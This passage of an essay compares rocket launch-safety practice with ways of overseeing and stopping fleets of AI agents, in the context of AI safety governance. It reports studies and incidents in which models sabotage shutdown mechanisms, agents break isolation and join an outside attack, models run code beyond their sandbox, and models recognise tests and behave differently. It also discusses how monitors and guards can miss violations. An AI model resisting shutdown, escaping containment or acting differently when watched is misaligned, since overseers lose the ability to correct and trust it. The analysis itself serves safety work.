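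The outside auditor does the review, and the company grants no more waivers of that kind until the review is finished. A server can therefore run on waivers for at most 28 days before an outsider examines the problem. If NASA had used the same rule, the third booster waiver would have gone to someone outside the project almost four months before Challenger's last launch.

The auditor may find that the criterion itself is wrong. Suppose most requests come from customers whose data change only once a week, so a backup from two days ago is as good as one from yesterday. The company could test 200 restorations from older backups on such servers. If the results are good, the head of safety and the auditor may change the limit from 24 hours to 48 for those servers only. They write down in advance that they will return to 24 hours if any customer loses needed data because of the change, so that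 nobody can later explain the loss away.

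## Which parts of spaceflight practice transfer to AI

The server company took its limits, timers and waiver rules from rocket launch teams. These teams can simulate how a rocket fails, tell a useful flight from a useless one, and calculate where debris would land. They watch one vehicle for a matter of minutes, and it flies the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Launch methods depend on all of these conditions, and AI deployments meet some of them much better than others.

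### Simulated failures and useful work

Launch engineers simulate failures from known physics, so a few hundred trajectories can show most of what a steering fault might do. An AI developer can instead run the real system thousands of times for much less than the price of a launch, but the results depend heavily on the situations the developer invents.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, compares experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown. When a shutdown would have interrupted their task, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the resistance rate was about 16%. Perez concludes that such experiments prove that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. The server company likewise has to guess how often its agents would delete a database.

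A rocket that can no longer reach a useful orbit is worth little to its owner, so ending its flight sacrifices little. AI work seldom has such a clear cutoff. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set a cutoff by topic, using classifiers that sent requests touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A cutoff like this also affects students and people repairing security flaws, because the same explanation of a flaw can help a defender or an attacker.

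An agent with a narrow task is more like a rocket. Perez describes agents that drift, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they have gone too far. He cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of such violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. If the server agents drifted in the same way, with each copy taking one action every 72 seconds, the company would have an average of more than four minutes' warning before a flagged violation.

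### Duration, number and place

Agents can work for hours or days. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes systems taking on longer and more autonomous tasks, and the institute expects oversight to matter more as they do. Small error rates add up over long periods. A trigger with a one-in-a-million chance of a false abort in a ten-minute flight would have about a 5% chance of one in a year of continuous running. But the server fleet's rehearsal produces plenty of evidence within days, while a new rocket may fly only a few times a year.

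The number of agents is a bigger problem. A range safety officer knows which rocket to stop, but an operator running many AI agents may not know which of them are causing harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Perez, they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board and reached the open internet, where 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

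Agents can also start other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which each sub-agent's credentials derive from those of the agent above it, so revoking one agent's credentials also revokes those of every agent below it. This would make a whole chain of agents as easy to stop as a single agent, as long as they used only the access their operator gave them.

Flight termination has no equivalent for a model that anyone can download. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. Once thousands of strangers have copies of a model, its developer cannot shut down every copy. The developer's last decision is whether to release the model, so the developer has to rely entirely on the go/no-go criteria.

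The server company's access limits show where an agent could do harm, since it can damage only what it can reach. This no longer holds if the limits fail. In a misconfigured test at AISI, a model ran code on a service outside the institute's systems, though it did no damage. Some harm also has no location, because anyone can copy a false rumour or a recipe for a toxin.

### Systems that can recognise a test

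AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, so unlike an engine on a test stand, they could perform better because they are being measured. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

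That study measured an ability, and it is less clear how much models act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little effect on models' answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points to training that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the reduction may therefore appear only in tests.

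*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, treating the problem as a launch team would treat a missing reading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder check, in which the developer compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model past its safeguards. But the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

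The server company's rehearsal is therefore weaker evidence than an engine test. Its ten million harmless actions put an upper bound on the likely rate of harm only if the agents behave the same way for customers.

This problem affects the stop much less, provided the stop does not depend on the model's obedience, which can fail. Some models resist shutdown, while in another case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

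### What safety engineers offer

Many researchers have looked to nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance for ways to regulate AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, calls this work relatively new and suggests that policies such as the EU's AI Act created the demand for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write as engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

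1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the design and the finished system meet the requirements.
8. Assemble the whole argument.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents in modern aircraft have come from gaps in the requirements, and none from a failure of verification. In the Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

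A general-purpose model makes nearly every step hard. Its developer doesn't know where customers will use it, so the list of hazards is incomplete. Nobody understands its workings well enough to verify them, which leaves only tests from the outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby say these give "very low confidence". Extreme risks call for failure rates of around one in a billion per hour. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. Even if all 2,000 server agents ran constantly and failed independently, they would need about 170 years.

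Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a separate, simpler "guard" around the model, thoroughly checked, to enforce limits much as a flight termination system does. Nuclear operators can similarly keep a reactor safe by watching a few values, such as temperature and pressure, without following every detail of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer safety arguments based on design to those based on probability. For example, a civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. The server company's cap on dangerous steps supports an argument of this kind, since the cap holds however badly the agents behave, as long as the software enforcing it works.

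Guards suit tasks that are easier to check than to do. A program can easily check whether a backup exists, but judging whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner may be as hard as writing the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company frameworks they examined mentioned guards. Companies have since put classifiers around their models, but a classifier is a learned system whose errors nobody can fully predict.

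Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following the practice behind it. Most of these researchers' arguments concern a finished model in which testers found no serious problem. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. But AI developers can't yet predict how most of their decisions will affect a model's behaviour, and Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not work well for AI. Their advice is still useful for decisions with more predictable effects, such as what dangerous material to leave out of the training data.

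### Whether existing thresholds should bind AI

Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in critical systems to meet the standards that already apply there. One such standard is the safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective system may fail when needed. The limit is 10% at level 1 and 0.01% at level 4.

Claude Code's monitor has a measured miss rate of 17%, which would be too high even for level 1. If the server company's two ways to stop its fleet failed independently, both would fail at once about 0.09% of the time, which is just low enough for level 3.

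The best argument for this position is that people already have this protection. If a power plant replaces a component with an AI system, its neighbours should not have to accept more danger because the new part is harder to test.

But such thresholds apply only to particular uses. Khlaaf and Myers West stress this themselves, noting that aviation authorities certify a type of aircraft for specific requirements and have no standard test for a "generic" vehicle. Existing thresholds can therefore constrain an AI system in a power plant, but none is defined for a general-purpose chatbot.

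Extreme harms cause another difficulty. Feakins and colleagues note that if a failure could end humanity, its severity appears infinite, so multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives no usable answer. For hard cases, British safety regulation has the principle of reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. Someone still has to judge when that point has been reached, and at present that is usually the developer.

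### Borrowing from flight tests and Apollo

In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor recommends envelope expansion, a method from flight testing. The envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Test pilots begin in the middle of it, with a run along the ground and then a short flight around the airfield. They then approach the limits in small steps, gathering evidence at each one before anyone relies on the aircraft in those conditions.

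This step-by-step approach works best when a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour. O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, acknowledges that AI may give different outputs for the same input and misbehave even inside its tested range. The server company's staged restart similarly limits the damage from a fault. But as more copies run, they encounter more kinds of server, so the last stage may still produce a situation that no copy has handled before.

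*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* proposes larger steps, with an independent body that can stop a developer from moving to the next level of capability. NASA tested the command module in Earth orbit on Apollo 7, orbited the Moon on Apollo 8, tested the lunar module on Apollo 9 and rehearsed a landing on Apollo 10. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA halted the programme for 20 months. The essay argues that this pause helped NASA reach the Moon, while the Soviet Union continued without pausing and never reached it.

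Two space programmes are too few to prove that pausing was the reason. The essay's claim that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit its schedule is also too generous. NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon earlier than planned because the lunar module was late. Apollo is therefore better evidence for careful review at each step than for a fixed order of steps.

NASA could also set its own pace, but an AI company that waits can't make its rivals wait. The essay proposes a mandatory wait of at least 60 business days for outside evaluators to examine each leading model. Companies that wait would then no longer be at a disadvantage to rivals under the same law, but they would still be at a disadvantage to companies elsewhere.

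### Critics of the comparison

Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* argues that safety engineering is a poor guide to the worst AI risks. Safety engineers usually deal with unexpected interactions among many parts that they understand, whereas an AI system may have few parts, one of which nobody understands. They also seldom face an adversary, while Redwood Research worries about models that work against their developers.

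Range safety partly addresses this objection because it never relies on the rocket's guidance system being right. Separate tracking and a separate destruct command would also be useful against an uncooperative model. The reliability figures apply less well to AI because a capable model, unlike a broken rocket, might search for gaps in its termination system. If it found one weakness that defeated both of the server company's stops, the calculated 0.09% would no longer hold.

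Another answer is that if nobody can make an aircraft-style safety case for a powerful model, the problem may be the model rather than the standard. People would not normally board an aircraft if its builders could not explain why it was safe.

*Against most AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) objects more generally that people mistake analogies for arguments. A vivid comparison can suggest that someone has a credible model of how AI will behave when nobody does. This is a good reason not to infer from exploding rockets that AI will cause disasters, but it counts less against using launch practice as a source of questions. For example, an AI company should ask what happens when its monitoring data stop, but it must use its own outages to find the answer.

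*Analysis of key AI analogies* warns that relying on any single comparison creates blind spots. Launch practice has a blind spot for slow harm, which may have no moment at which anyone could call an abort. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, worry about mediocre AI that gradually erodes trust in institutions or makes people worse at their jobs.

### Sorting the features

Chemical plants and railways, which Perez compares with AI agents, are a better guide than spaceflight to how agents should be stopped. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can release the gas that operators are trying to contain, so they shut it down in a set order. Stopping one train affects those behind it, so railway controllers coordinate the stop across the network. Operators stopping a fleet of agents halfway through 100 updates need to do both.

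| Feature | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Written criteria** | As it stands | They need only a measurement, a limit and a deadline. |
| **Waiver rules** | As it stands | Managers in both fields face pressure to make exceptions. |
| **Data-loss timers** | As it stands | They work without anyone knowing why the data stopped. |
| **Latency budgets** | If changed | A fleet has no physical top speed, so its operator has to impose one. |
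| **Conditional limits** | If changed | Normal readings differ between customers, so each needs its own range. |
| **Staged tests** | If changed | Models may act differently in tests, so close monitoring has to continue in real use. |
| **Independent authority** | If changed | Outsiders need raw data, and have to approve automatic limits in advance because people react too slowly. |
| **Numerical casualty limits** | No | Nobody can calculate the probability of most AI harms, though a cap on harm per incident can work for contained agents. |
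| **Switching off the stop late in the flight** | No | An AI deployment has no equivalent of reaching orbit. |
| **Destruction as the final action** | No | Deleting a model destroys evidence, misses copies elsewhere and leaves its earlier commands running. |

Written criteria transfer easily, but people do not always follow them. Perez cites a finding that airline pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require them to abandon every one. An AI operator can reduce this problem by automatically enforcing the criteria that software can measure.

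*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires detection and intervention to be faster than the AI system for any action that matters to safety. For the server fleet, no person could react fast enough to meet this requirement. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA says its hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. A check before each dangerous step does not have to be this fast, because the step waits for the check.

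How much an operator gains from borrowing spaceflight's stopping mechanisms or its lines of authority depends on the kind of harm. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases analyzed. These figures probably leave out many systems that someone stopped before they did harm. Where a stop had been possible, agents and physical systems mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. For harms such as deepfakes and fraud, someone usually had the means, but nobody had clear authority to use them.
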